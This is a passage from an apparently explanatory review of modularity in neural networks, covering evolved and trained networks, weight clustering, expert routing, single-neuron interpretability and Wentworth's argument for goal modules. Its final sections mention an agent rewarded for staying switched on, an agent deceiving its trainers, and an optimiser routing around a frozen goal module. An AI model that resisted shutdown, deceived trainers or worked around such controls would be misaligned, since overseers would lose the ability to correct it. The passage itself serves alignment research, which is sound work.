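The two middle columns show how well a weighted sum of the numbers in each place could recover the task's parts. With worked examples, a weighted sum could not recover the parts from the description but easily recovered them from the hidden layer. Networks that failed to generalise lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the input listed the modules explicitly. Similarly, the kinds of prompt that four image generators handled well tended to be those whose parts could be read from the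 models' activity. One kind of prompt asked for an animal with food for eyes and a particular item of clothing.

These networks had no built-in modules, but they may still have developed some. Redhardt and colleagues did not measure Q or disable parts of the networks, and being able to read information from a network is not by itself evidence of separate computations. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) found evidence that ordinary models contain subnetworks for separate subroutines, and the arithmetic subnetworks that Shi and colleagues recombined also came from a fully connected network. The scaling results therefore suggest that modularity does not need to be imposed, but they leave open whether some form of functional modularity is necessary.

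The fully connected networks of Qian and colleagues failed to generalize where those of Redhardt and colleagues succeeded, probably because they were trained on much less varied data. In training on the hill task, each sign of one of the two inputs appeared with only one sign of the other. In the larger experiments of Redhardt and colleagues, each module appeared in many combinations. Generalization also suffered in those experiments when they left a module out of training or kept groups of modules apart. Including a few very rare modules hurt generalization, though including a few very common ones did not.

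Other experiments also show that variety matters more than the amount of data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which combinations of visual features appeared in training. In basic settings with limited variety, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on unseen combinations. They report that adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough to fix this, but using more classes with the same number of images improved generalization. Redhardt and colleagues report that architecture also affects how much data a network needs, since transformers did better than fully connected networks with the same number of training tasks.

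### Noise and unusual inputs

Modularity could make networks more robust by keeping errors from spreading. In a modular network, an output that should depend only on x₁ has no connection to the other inputs. A non-modular network may compute

f₁(x₁) + g(x₂, x₃, x₄),

where g is made up of several terms that cancel to zero. Noise in the hidden units upsets the cancellation, and the leftover terms add to the error. This is the explanation that Qian and colleagues give for the robustness of networks whose modules emerged under the weighted-activity penalty.

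Their comparison with L2-trained networks is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out another. The weighted-activity penalty directly reduces the error that this kind of noise causes, so it should make a network more robust whether or not modules appear.

Hamidi and colleagues found that networks with imposed modules withstood random changes to their connections better than non-modular networks did. However, the modular networks were more fragile when the researchers changed the time constants, which set how quickly each unit responds. Errors also spread along the chain of modules, so the modules for the hardest tasks suffered most.

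Mittal and colleagues tested models on inputs unlike those in training, with a wider range of numbers or a different sequence length. The fully specialised model again had the advantage, especially with many rules, but modular models trained in the ordinary way lost much of that advantage. These tests changed the inputs but kept the same rules, so they do not measure whether a network can combine known parts in new ways.

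### Does regularization work by creating modules?

Regularization is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. The forum post that cites both sets of evolutionary experiments argues that regularization methods, including L1 and L2 penalties, dropout and pruning, improve generalization by making networks more modular.

Researchers have tested the first step by training otherwise identical networks with and without each method. The results contradict the general claim. L2 penalties did not produce modules in the experiments by Qian and colleagues, and the effect of L1 depended on the task. Dropout did raise several modularity scores. The post argues that dropout rewards redundancy and that redundant systems have to be modular, but near-copies of a single unit are also redundant without necessarily forming modules.

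Intervention experiments support the second step, that modularity improves generalization, only for imposed modules that suit the task. The clearest evidence comes from the separate channels in the hill experiment, where the networks differed in wiring but all used the same regularization. For emergent modules, the evidence is mostly correlational, and Chen and Murata's direct intervention on the weights between groups does not support the step. The post relies on evolved networks that adapted quickly to a switched goal, but they did so through further evolution, whereas regularization is usually meant to improve performance on new data without further training.

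Even if both steps were true, regularization might improve generalization in some other way. For example, a model with a single weight has no parts to separate. Suppose the weight's true value is 0.5, and training on noisy data gives an estimate that is right on average but has a variance of 0.25. The expected squared error is then 0.25. An L2 penalty that halves every estimate introduces a bias of 0.25 but cuts the variance to 0.0625, so the expected squared error becomes

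0.25² + 0.0625 = 0.125.

The penalty halves the error without creating any modules.

The hill experiment also shows that L2 regularization can leave a network without the useful division. All three networks used weight decay, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty under ordinary gradient descent, and the fully connected one still failed on the held-out quarters. A direct test of the post's argument would apply a regularizer that normally produces modules, such as dropout, and add a second penalty to keep the modularity score at its original level. If generalization improved as much as with dropout alone, the modules could not be the reason for the improvement.

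## How decomposable large trained models are

Most experiments on emergent modularity used small networks and tasks whose parts the researchers knew in advance. Large language models learn to predict many kinds of text, without any explicit division of the task into parts. Researchers have looked for modules in these models' weights, in groups of neurons and in single neurons, and the results differ between these levels.

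Much of this work concerns the feedforward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. Each feedforward neuron computes its activity from a list of numbers that all the layers share, multiplies a fixed vector by that activity, and adds the result to the list.

### Clusters in the weights

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, described pretrained networks as "highly unclusterable". Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, gave figures for this. They divide a layer's inputs and outputs into k groups each, pair the groups, and compute

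C = (sum of squared weights inside the paired groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

C is 1 if no connections run between different pairs of groups. If the weights are spread evenly and the groups are equal in size, C is 1/k.

They found the groups by adapting the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues. With two groups, where an even spread gives 0.5, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 and the small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60. With four groups, where an even spread gives 0.25, Pythia-70m scored 0.24.

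The score of 0.6 is less impressive than it looks because, as with Q, even random weights have some division that scores well. One layer in the image classifier has 64 inputs and 64 outputs. For a layer of that size with random, normally distributed weights, splitting the inputs at random and putting each output with the half it connects to more strongly gives an average score of 0.57. However, the published algorithm groups inputs and outputs separately and lists no step for pairing the groups, so poor pairings may have lowered some scores.

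Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be modular by minimising L − λC, where L is the task loss. They assigned neurons in advance to arbitrary groups of equal size, because starting from the clusters the algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage. Training therefore determines only what each group does, whereas with an L1 or length penalty it also determines where the boundaries between groups fall. Two epochs of further training raised Pythia-70m's score with four groups from 0.24 to 0.97.

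The penalty also made circuits smaller. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, a program removed connections that did not help the network recognise that category. The circuits left in ordinary networks had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those left in clustered ones. For handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38 per cent. Some groups of neurons specialised in particular categories. For example, one group could recognise deer by itself, and the network failed on deer without it.

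The evidence of specialisation is weaker for language models. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on Wikipedia text, with its feedforward neurons divided into four groups, and tested each group with the other three switched off. In the ordinary model, no single group was enough for a correct prediction on about 30 per cent of samples, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model. But in the modular model, three of the four groups were often each enough on their own. Either those groups were interchangeable on those samples or the layer hardly mattered, so these cases are not evidence of specialisation.

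Golechha and colleagues report that overall performance did not drop on the models and tasks they studied. For GPT-2 small, however, they tracked only the loss on a subset of Wikipedia during brief further training, which is weak evidence about the model's other abilities. They also note that a modular layer can represent fewer functions.

### Assigning computations to chosen regions

Designers can also choose which part of a network learns something without restricting the network's connections. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward pass unchanged but blocks some gradients during backpropagation. The blocked gradients vary with the training example, so different examples update different parts of the network.

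In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. Images of 0 to 4 were used to train only the first half of this code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. An L1 penalty on the code encouraged the halves to specialise. A separate decoder that received only the second half learned to reconstruct 5 to 9, but gave nearly the same blurred output for every digit from 0 to 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs.

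Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small language model trained on children's stories, directed most of the learning from selected words in stories about forests and trees to those neurons, and deleted them after training. Retraining the model on the deleted material was then nearly as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen those stories. In a larger model, they directed learning from only the word "California" to one entry in the list of numbers that the model's layers share, and unlabeled related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that entry too. Gradient descent can therefore produce separable regions in a transformer, but in these experiments the designers chose the regions and part of their content.

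### Experts

Another approach is to group the neurons of a trained model. MoEfication, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, sorts the feedforward neurons of a pretrained language model into groups called experts. According to Golechha and colleagues, it then activates only some of the groups for each input. This can save computation even if the experts do not correspond to separate abilities, because the saving only requires that many neurons contribute little to a given input.

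Mixture-of-experts models are divided into experts by design. A small component called the router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few experts in each layer. Training usually determines what the experts specialise in, but designers can also set this. Cloud and colleagues mention a 2021 model with one expert per domain of text in each layer. Disabling a domain's expert made the model behave roughly like one that had not trained on that domain.

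In a mixture-of-experts model, a trained router sends each token to particular experts, which can make an expert's neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, all its neurons will seem specialised for code, even if they would also respond to other text. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested for this effect in two such models. Neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them, in that their strongest activity fell on few distinct tokens. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm replaced the router in sorting the same tokens. Much of the apparent specialisation in these two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The test did not measure which abilities a model loses when an expert is removed.

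### Groups of neurons that matter for different tasks

The best evidence for functional modularity in large models comes from disabling neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

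Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers estimated

(change in activity between the two problems) × (slope of the model's preference for one answer over the other).

This approximates how much the answer would change if the neuron's activity were replaced with its activity from the other problem. They then made this replacement in the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and measured accuracy on the remaining tasks.

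| Task type used to choose the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same type | Accuracy lost on tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Vocabulary alone probably does not explain the result, because GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

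The models are still far from dividing cleanly into four parts. The selected sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for two tasks of the same type and by 3.0 per cent for tasks of different types. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks of different types shared far more important neurons than expected by chance. The experiment shows that the selected neurons are necessary, but not that they could do a task without the other 99.9 per cent.

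Han and colleagues argue that specialisation does not require a penalty on activity, because the training loss does not penalise a language model for using many neurons. If so, gradient descent on varied data can produce some functional modularity without the pressures that worked in the evolutionary experiments. Their study did not examine whether the wiring had formed groups.

A second study, *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), found that some kinds of text separate and others do not. It examined 939,008 feedforward neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, comparing four domains at a time. A neuron's share for a domain is its average activity there divided by the sum of its averages in all four, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each domain.

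No neuron had a share above 0.6 when the domains were academic subjects, but about 1 per cent did when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for each domain and compared the damage with that from switching off random neurons.

For languages and code, the loss on the neurons' own domain rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats, depending on the model, and the loss on other domains hardly changed. A rise of 1.8 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability. For academic subjects, the damage was less selective. Accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on the neurons' own subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85 per cent of the time. A domain can therefore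 be easy to identify from a model's activity even when the model has no separate set of neurons for it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate sets of neurons form only when the training data use different tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, but questions about biology and physics share most of theirs. This does not fit well with the separation of reasoning types, since those tasks were also largely in English. The studies may conflict because one selected neurons by their average activity and the other by their estimated effect on the answer, and because the models differed greatly in size. Both studies found a link between mathematics and code. Arithmetic and code shared many important neurons in the larger models, and switching off code-selective neurons in the smaller ones cut accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching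 off random neurons.

Other attempts to divide models have had mixed results. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts neurons into 10, 15 or 20 groups with recognisable themes. With 10 groups, one covers writing, but with 20 it splits into creative, formal and professional writing, so the number of modules depends partly on how many groups the method is set to produce. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025), training only the components associated with a skill worked about as well as training randomly chosen ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing selected components can impair particular language functions, but the impairments are highly entangled.

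### The dispute over single neurons

Many researchers had given up on single neurons as units of explanation. Anthropic (2023) noted that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. In the image model Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

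In October 2026 Nick Cammarata challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Another 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

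Cammarata argues that many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses develop gradually from what it first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they have in common.

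Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the ship *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it is single-purpose only under a generous definition of "related". The same media summary reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of top models.

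Goodfire's more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, because the test would not distinguish a neuron that responds to Colorado from one that responds to all American states. Most neurons had one dominant role, although Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic.

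A much smaller model, Gemma 3 270M, also has clear counter-examples. *DUNE* (2026) describes three of its neurons that each respond to several kinds of text, including one that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. The three were chosen as examples, so they can't show how common such neurons are.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's computation. They interpreted each neuron's output vector by the words it promotes, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

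One of their examples shows why the two approaches can classify the same neuron differently. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct becomes active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to have two unrelated functions, but in both cases it adds the word "John". Lange and colleagues had found a similar disagreement in small networks between grouping units by what activates them and by what they affect.

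### From single-purpose neurons to modules

Even if every neuron detected exactly one feature, a network might not divide into modules. Suppose a network has four such neurons and performs four tasks, each of which needs two neurons: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. Removing any one neuron harms two tasks, and any split of the neurons into two groups leaves at least two tasks that need neurons from both.

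Large models combine many neurons at every step. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a readable neuron is easier to study, but it may not belong to a part that can be removed cleanly. Likewise, a small circuit in a weight-sparse model may share its neurons with other computations.

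Conversely, a network whose weights cluster poorly can still have functional modules. Suppose one neuron is active only in Chinese text and another only in English text, and both add to every entry in the shared list with weights of the same size. Any division that puts the two neurons in different groups has a C of 0.5, the score for an even spread. Yet removing either neuron affects only the language in which it is active. A measure based on weights alone misses this separation because it doesn't depend on when each neuron is active.

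The language-selective neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found may work in a similar way, although the weight-clustering study did not test the same models. These neurons were scattered throughout each layer's list of neurons, and every block of 128 adjacent neurons contained at least one. We can infer little about the wiring from their positions, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Separate computations can also occupy subspaces that no grouping of neurons reveals, as the content and style subspaces of an image model suggest.

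Trying to remove specific knowledge from a trained model tests how separable that knowledge is from the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The knowledge might be too entangled with the rest of the model to remove, or these methods might not target the neurons that hold it.

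## The argument from a modular environment to decomposable AI systems

A selection argument infers a system's structure from what its training or evolution rewarded. If only systems that do well at a task survive, and doing well requires a certain structure, then the survivors have that structure, and we can know this without looking inside them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed looking for theorems of this kind. Some existing results discussed in *Selection Theorems* show only that a system without the structure does worse than some other system. They don't show whether the selection process would find the better system.

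In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their mathematical models of the bacterium are simple dynamical systems, and they have no method for finding its goals in those models.

### Wentworth's case for modularity

In *Evolution of Modularity*, which draws on a textbook by Uri Alon, Wentworth argues that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". Animals have to breathe, eat and move. A new habitat may offer different food but the same air, so it helps if the gut can change without the lungs changing too. Ribosomes, by contrast, build proteins, a job that hardly varies, and most of their pieces have no obvious function of their own. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it.

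The argument assumes that the environment is modular. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth notes that this would follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a small amount of information about any part of the world summarises most of what is relevant to distant parts. For example, a driver needs to know another car's position and speed, but not where its atoms are. Humans and many other kinds of mind, including AI systems, would also use the same summaries. If the hypothesis is true, the summaries mark the boundaries along which parts of the environment can change separately.

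Wentworth also asks whether agents have separate modules for their goals, their model of the world and their search for good actions, and expects that large agents evolved in complex enough environments do. Applied to trained AI systems, the argument needs five premises:

1. The world varies in modular ways.
2. Training exposes the system to that variation.
3. The optimiser favours structure that adapts to it.
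4. The resulting modules match the parts of the environment.
5. People can find the modules.

### Variation in the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the best defence of the first premise, and some features of the world, such as terrain and food supply, seem to vary more or less independently. But a part of the world can have a short summary without varying independently of other parts. For example, winter brings cold, snow and scarce food together. A few numbers can describe each, but an animal that has known only ordinary winters has never faced one without the others. A single mixed response to all three would serve it well, and the theory of Dorrell and colleagues predicts mixed units when combinations such as cold without snow are missing.

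The definition of a modular environment is another difficulty. The AI Safety Camp team, which Wentworth mentored, first treated a goal as modular if people tend to think about it in a modular way. Its later definition requires that suitable modular networks exist. Both definitions describe solutions rather than the world itself, so calling an environment modular in this sense assumes that a modular solution exists, but not that training will find it.

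Some biologists have tried to make the argument without the first premise. Many environments don't change in obviously modular ways, but a modular organism might still have an advantage in a stable environment, because it can improve one ability without damaging the others. The fixed-goal experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, because evolved systems that started out modular lost their modularity.

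### When the input signals the change

The simplest defence of the second premise is that large models train on text about many subjects. Each small batch of examples also gives a slightly different loss, and the AI Safety Camp team wondered whether this acts like a mild form of varying goals.

The difficulty is that the variation is in these models' inputs, while their goal stays the same. One reader of the team's work imagined a microbe that lives about a week, so that some generations are born in summer and others in winter. Evolution could alter the genome every season, as in the experiments with varying goals, or it could produce a genome with a season sensor, which can trigger the right behaviour all year without further changes. Likewise, a person who learns what temperature is and why it matters can handle hot and cold days without relearning everything.

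A language model is like the microbe with the sensor. Its training always rewards predicting the next token, and the preceding text shows whether to continue in French or in Python. Because the model can switch between them without being rewired, being easy to rewire gives it no advantage.

The team replied that its account of varying goals does not directly cover the microbe, and pointed to research on specialisation. In one simulation of gene networks, different starting conditions led the same network to different patterns of activity, and the networks became modular when those patterns overlapped. The team saw this as the same process, except that the network has already adjusted to both goals. It stores both solutions, and the starting conditions select one. This is a reasonable defence of shared parts, but it changes the argument. Networks are now rewarded for storing several behaviours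 efficiently, and an optimiser might do that without separating them into modules.

### What the optimiser rewards

Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeatedly changing the goal guides a population to a region where good solutions for the different goals lie close together, and this region seemed to correspond to modular networks. Ordinary gradient descent has no competing lineages among which selection could favour such closeness, so the third premise needs a different argument.

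One reader of the team's posts suggested that training several small parts should be easier than training one large network. The team pointed out that the optimiser receives only the combined loss. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two modules, which should be 1 and 0. If both modules output 1, the total is 2 instead of 1. Gradient descent on the two outputs lowers both equally until each is ½. The total is then right, but the first module has moved away from its correct value.

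The team did like a related idea, that interactions between weights become unmanageable as networks grow, so search can find only modular solutions. This would explain why large biological systems are modular and tiny evolved networks are not. But the weights in pretrained language models cluster poorly, which counts against the idea.

Wentworth offers a defence that does not depend on changing goals, the conjecture that modular solutions lie in broader optima, which are easier for an optimiser to find. One argument for it uses the curvature of the loss. For two weights, let a and b be the curvatures in the direction of each weight and c the strength of their interaction. The determinant of the curvature matrix is

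ab − c².

Wentworth concludes that the optimum is broadest when c is small, but this gets the direction wrong. The region where the loss stays below a given level has an area proportional to

1/√(ab − c²),

which grows with the interaction. If a and b are both 1, raising c from 0 to 0.8 makes the region two thirds larger.

Wentworth's other argument compares a module's size with the size of its interface. If a module has more weights than outputs, many changes to the weights should leave the outputs unchanged. But the outputs have to stay the same for every input. If a module has 100 weights and two outputs, and there are 256 possible images, a change to the weights has to meet 512 conditions, two for each image, and there may be no change that meets them all.

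### A theorem about what agents must distinguish

The fourth premise has some theoretical support. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that does well on a range of predictions must keep certain information. In a blog post about the paper, Nayebi says that Wentworth's observation about modularity inspired one of the results.

In Nayebi's set-up, after a history of observations and actions, an agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is how far its chance of winning falls below the best possible chance, as a share of that best chance. Suppose the event has a probability of 75 per cent after one history and 25 per cent after another, but the agent's memory is the same in both cases, so it has to bet the same way. If it always bets that the event will happen, its regret is zero after the first history. After the second,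 it wins 25 per cent of the time when it could win 75 per cent, so its regret is two thirds. Its average regret is one third, and no other way of betting lowers it.

The result on modularity applies this to tests that fall into separate families. Let p be one family's share of all tests and δ the average regret, and let both probabilities differ from one half by at least γ, in opposite directions. The chance that a random pair of histories and a random test from the family expose such a merger in memory is at most

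2δ/(pc), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

If γ is 0.25, a family makes up a quarter of the tests, and the average regret is 1 per cent, the limit is 12 per cent. The limit falls to zero as the regret does.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the property concerns which histories the agent tells apart, not how its memory is organised. An agent could store its whole history in a single code that mixes everything together and still satisfy the theorem. Any reversible scrambling of a memory preserves the distinctions, just as rotating a layer's activity does. The paper's discussion lists modular decomposition among the consequences of task demands, but the theorem does not establish this.

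According to a companion result, if the best bet depends on current circumstances that the latest observation does not reveal, a successful agent has to keep track of them in memory. This agrees with the season sensor example, since the agent adapts by remembering where it is and does not have to change its weights.

### Specialisation without separate wiring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected that the AI Safety Camp team was confusing specialisation, which concerns what parts do, with modularity, which concerns how they connect. A hundred thousand cells that pump blood and a hundred thousand that digest food will do better than two hundred thousand that each do both. This is a reason for cells to specialise, but it does not explain why the cells of each kind lie together.

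Byrnes argues that cells are grouped into organs for logistical reasons. Digestive cells have to be near the food, muscle cells have to line up so that their forces add together, and signals between distant cells are slow. If bodies could teleport materials and signals, heart cells and digestive cells might be scattered at random, with direct links from the lungs and gut to every other cell, and a diagram of the connections would not look modular. Neurons in software are roughly like this, because in a fully connected layer a link to any neuron in the next layer takes the same amount of computation.

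Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the team, replied that the two ideas are closely related. What a cell does depends on how its atoms are connected, so one can also ask why pumping and digesting happen in separate clusters of atoms instead of in a single cluster that does both. Bushnaq agreed that locality is one reason but doubted it is the only one, because designs on computers are sometimes modular without locality.

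Byrnes answered that a single cell can't both make stomach acid and send nerve signals well. A stomach cell needs a steady concentration of potassium to make acid, while a nerve cell sends signals by letting its potassium level drop and recover. Similarly, a chemical plant can't make ten products efficiently in one tank. Bushnaq suggested that another design might avoid the conflict, for example by sending signals without potassium. Bushnaq also distrusted the intuition that separate jobs need separate parts, because small neural networks often connect everything to everything and still reach a low loss. Bushnaq thought modularity might matter more for robustness than for the loss itself.

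Byrnes's distinction fits the experiments on trained networks well. A unit has only one activity at a time, much as a cell has one potassium level, so conflicting uses can favour specialised units. Units can specialise without having strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. In networks trained on many cognitive tasks, for example, specialised groups strongly inhibited one another. A length penalty changes the wiring by giving software neurons an artificial version of locality. The team noted that communication lines on computer chips do have lengths, but ordinary training does not include these lengths in the loss, so they would have an effect only if designers selected networks for their performance on the hardware.

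### Finding the modules

The best defence of the fifth premise is that if AI systems use the same abstractions as people, their modules should correspond to concepts that people already have. However, it helps people recognise an organ that its parts are close together, and the parts of a module in an artificial network may not be. Modules could be scattered through a layer, or lie in subspaces that researchers may find only if they already know which computations to look for.

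Nayebi also proves that if two agents do well on the same tests, and neither keeps distinctions that the tests do not require, each agent's memory can be translated into the other's. This supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the theorem sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be, so people may still be unable to read an agent's memory in terms of their own concepts.

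### An agent whose goal changes

The AI Safety Camp team proposed using varying goals to create a goal module. An agent would learn to move around a small two-dimensional world and pursue a series of objectives that all require the same navigation skills. The agent might develop one part for the current objective and another for navigation, perhaps if training also included a connection cost.

A corridor of ten cells shows why this might not happen. One possible agent stores the number of the goal cell, g. It moves right if its position is below g, left if it is above g, and stops when they are equal. If the goal moves from cell 4 to cell 7, only g has to change. Another agent stores a separate instruction for every cell. The same change of goal requires new instructions for cells 4, 5, 6 and 7, and no single part contains the goal. Both agents behave perfectly before the change, so their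 behaviour does not show which design training has produced.

Now suppose a cue in the input indicates the current goal. The agent can store an action for every combination of cue and position, or it can first work out the goal from the cue and then choose an action from the goal and its position. With C cues, G goals and N positions, the numbers of entries in the tables are

C × N and C + G × N.

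| Cues | Goals | Positions | One combined table | Separate goal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,100 |

If each goal has only one cue, the separate step saves no entries. If ten cues can indicate the same goal, it saves almost nine tenths of them. The separate step also makes a new cue for an old goal much easier to learn, since the agent needs one new entry instead of 100. Training is therefore more likely to favor a shared goal signal when many situations call for the same goal. However, networks are not tables, and gradient descent does not directly minimize the number of table entries, so this comparison can help us decide where to look for a goal module but does not prove that one will form.

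The team described its proposal as a vague idea for later, and no direct test of it appears to exist. The navigation networks of Soligo and colleagues come fairly close to one, because in the task with keys, the correct key varied while the skill of moving around stayed useful. The networks' two modules corresponded to directions of movement, and both used the input that identified the correct key, so neither module was dedicated to the goal. These networks were tiny, and their input identified the correct key directly, which left little for a goal module to compute.

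A better test would give the agent many kinds of cue for each goal. After training, experimenters could copy the suspected goal signal from one episode into another and see whether the agent heads for the first episode's goal, even from unfamiliar positions. They would also need to disable the part of the network that carries this signal and check that the agent can still avoid walls and obstacles. Comparing these networks with ones trained to switch between goals that share no skills would show whether the sharing matters.

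### Reading and editing goals

If all five premises held for an agent, researchers could expect to find a fairly compact signal for the goals that varied in training. They could read it to see what the agent is pursuing, and change it to redirect the agent without retraining its skills. At present this is a hypothesis to test on each system, and failing to find a goal module would not show that the system has no goals.

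The argument gives much less reason to expect a module for a goal that never varied. Wentworth reasons that constant requirements produce tangled structures like the ribosome. If every training episode rewarded an agent for staying switched on, the argument gives no reason to expect that this tendency would sit in a separate part. Yet constant goals like this are among those people would most want to inspect. The team considered keeping the goal fixed and varying what the agent has to do to achieve it, which might separate the changing skills from everything else. It has not reported testing this either.

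Wentworth suspects that an agent's goals are often better described as several competing sets of preferences, and that these goals refer to concepts in the agent's model of the world. If so, researchers would have to understand those concepts before they could interpret a goal module. Changing one set of preferences could also leave the others in place.

To illustrate where such research might lead, the team imagined training a weak agent with good goals, locating those goals, freezing their weights, and then training the rest of the system to be far more capable. A reader asked why an agent that already had good goals would need this protection. The team answered that an agent too weak to deceive its trainers is probably also too weak to preserve its goals through further training. The team strongly doubted the plan would work, because researchers still understand agents and selection far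 too little to outline real alignment strategies.

The plan also depends on the agent continuing to use the frozen part after further training, and the corridor agent shows how that could fail. Suppose researchers freeze g at 4, but a later part of the network can add a number c, so the agent compares its position with g + c. If further training rewards the agent for reaching cell 7, the optimiser can set c to 3. The agent then walks to cell 7, even though g is still 4.
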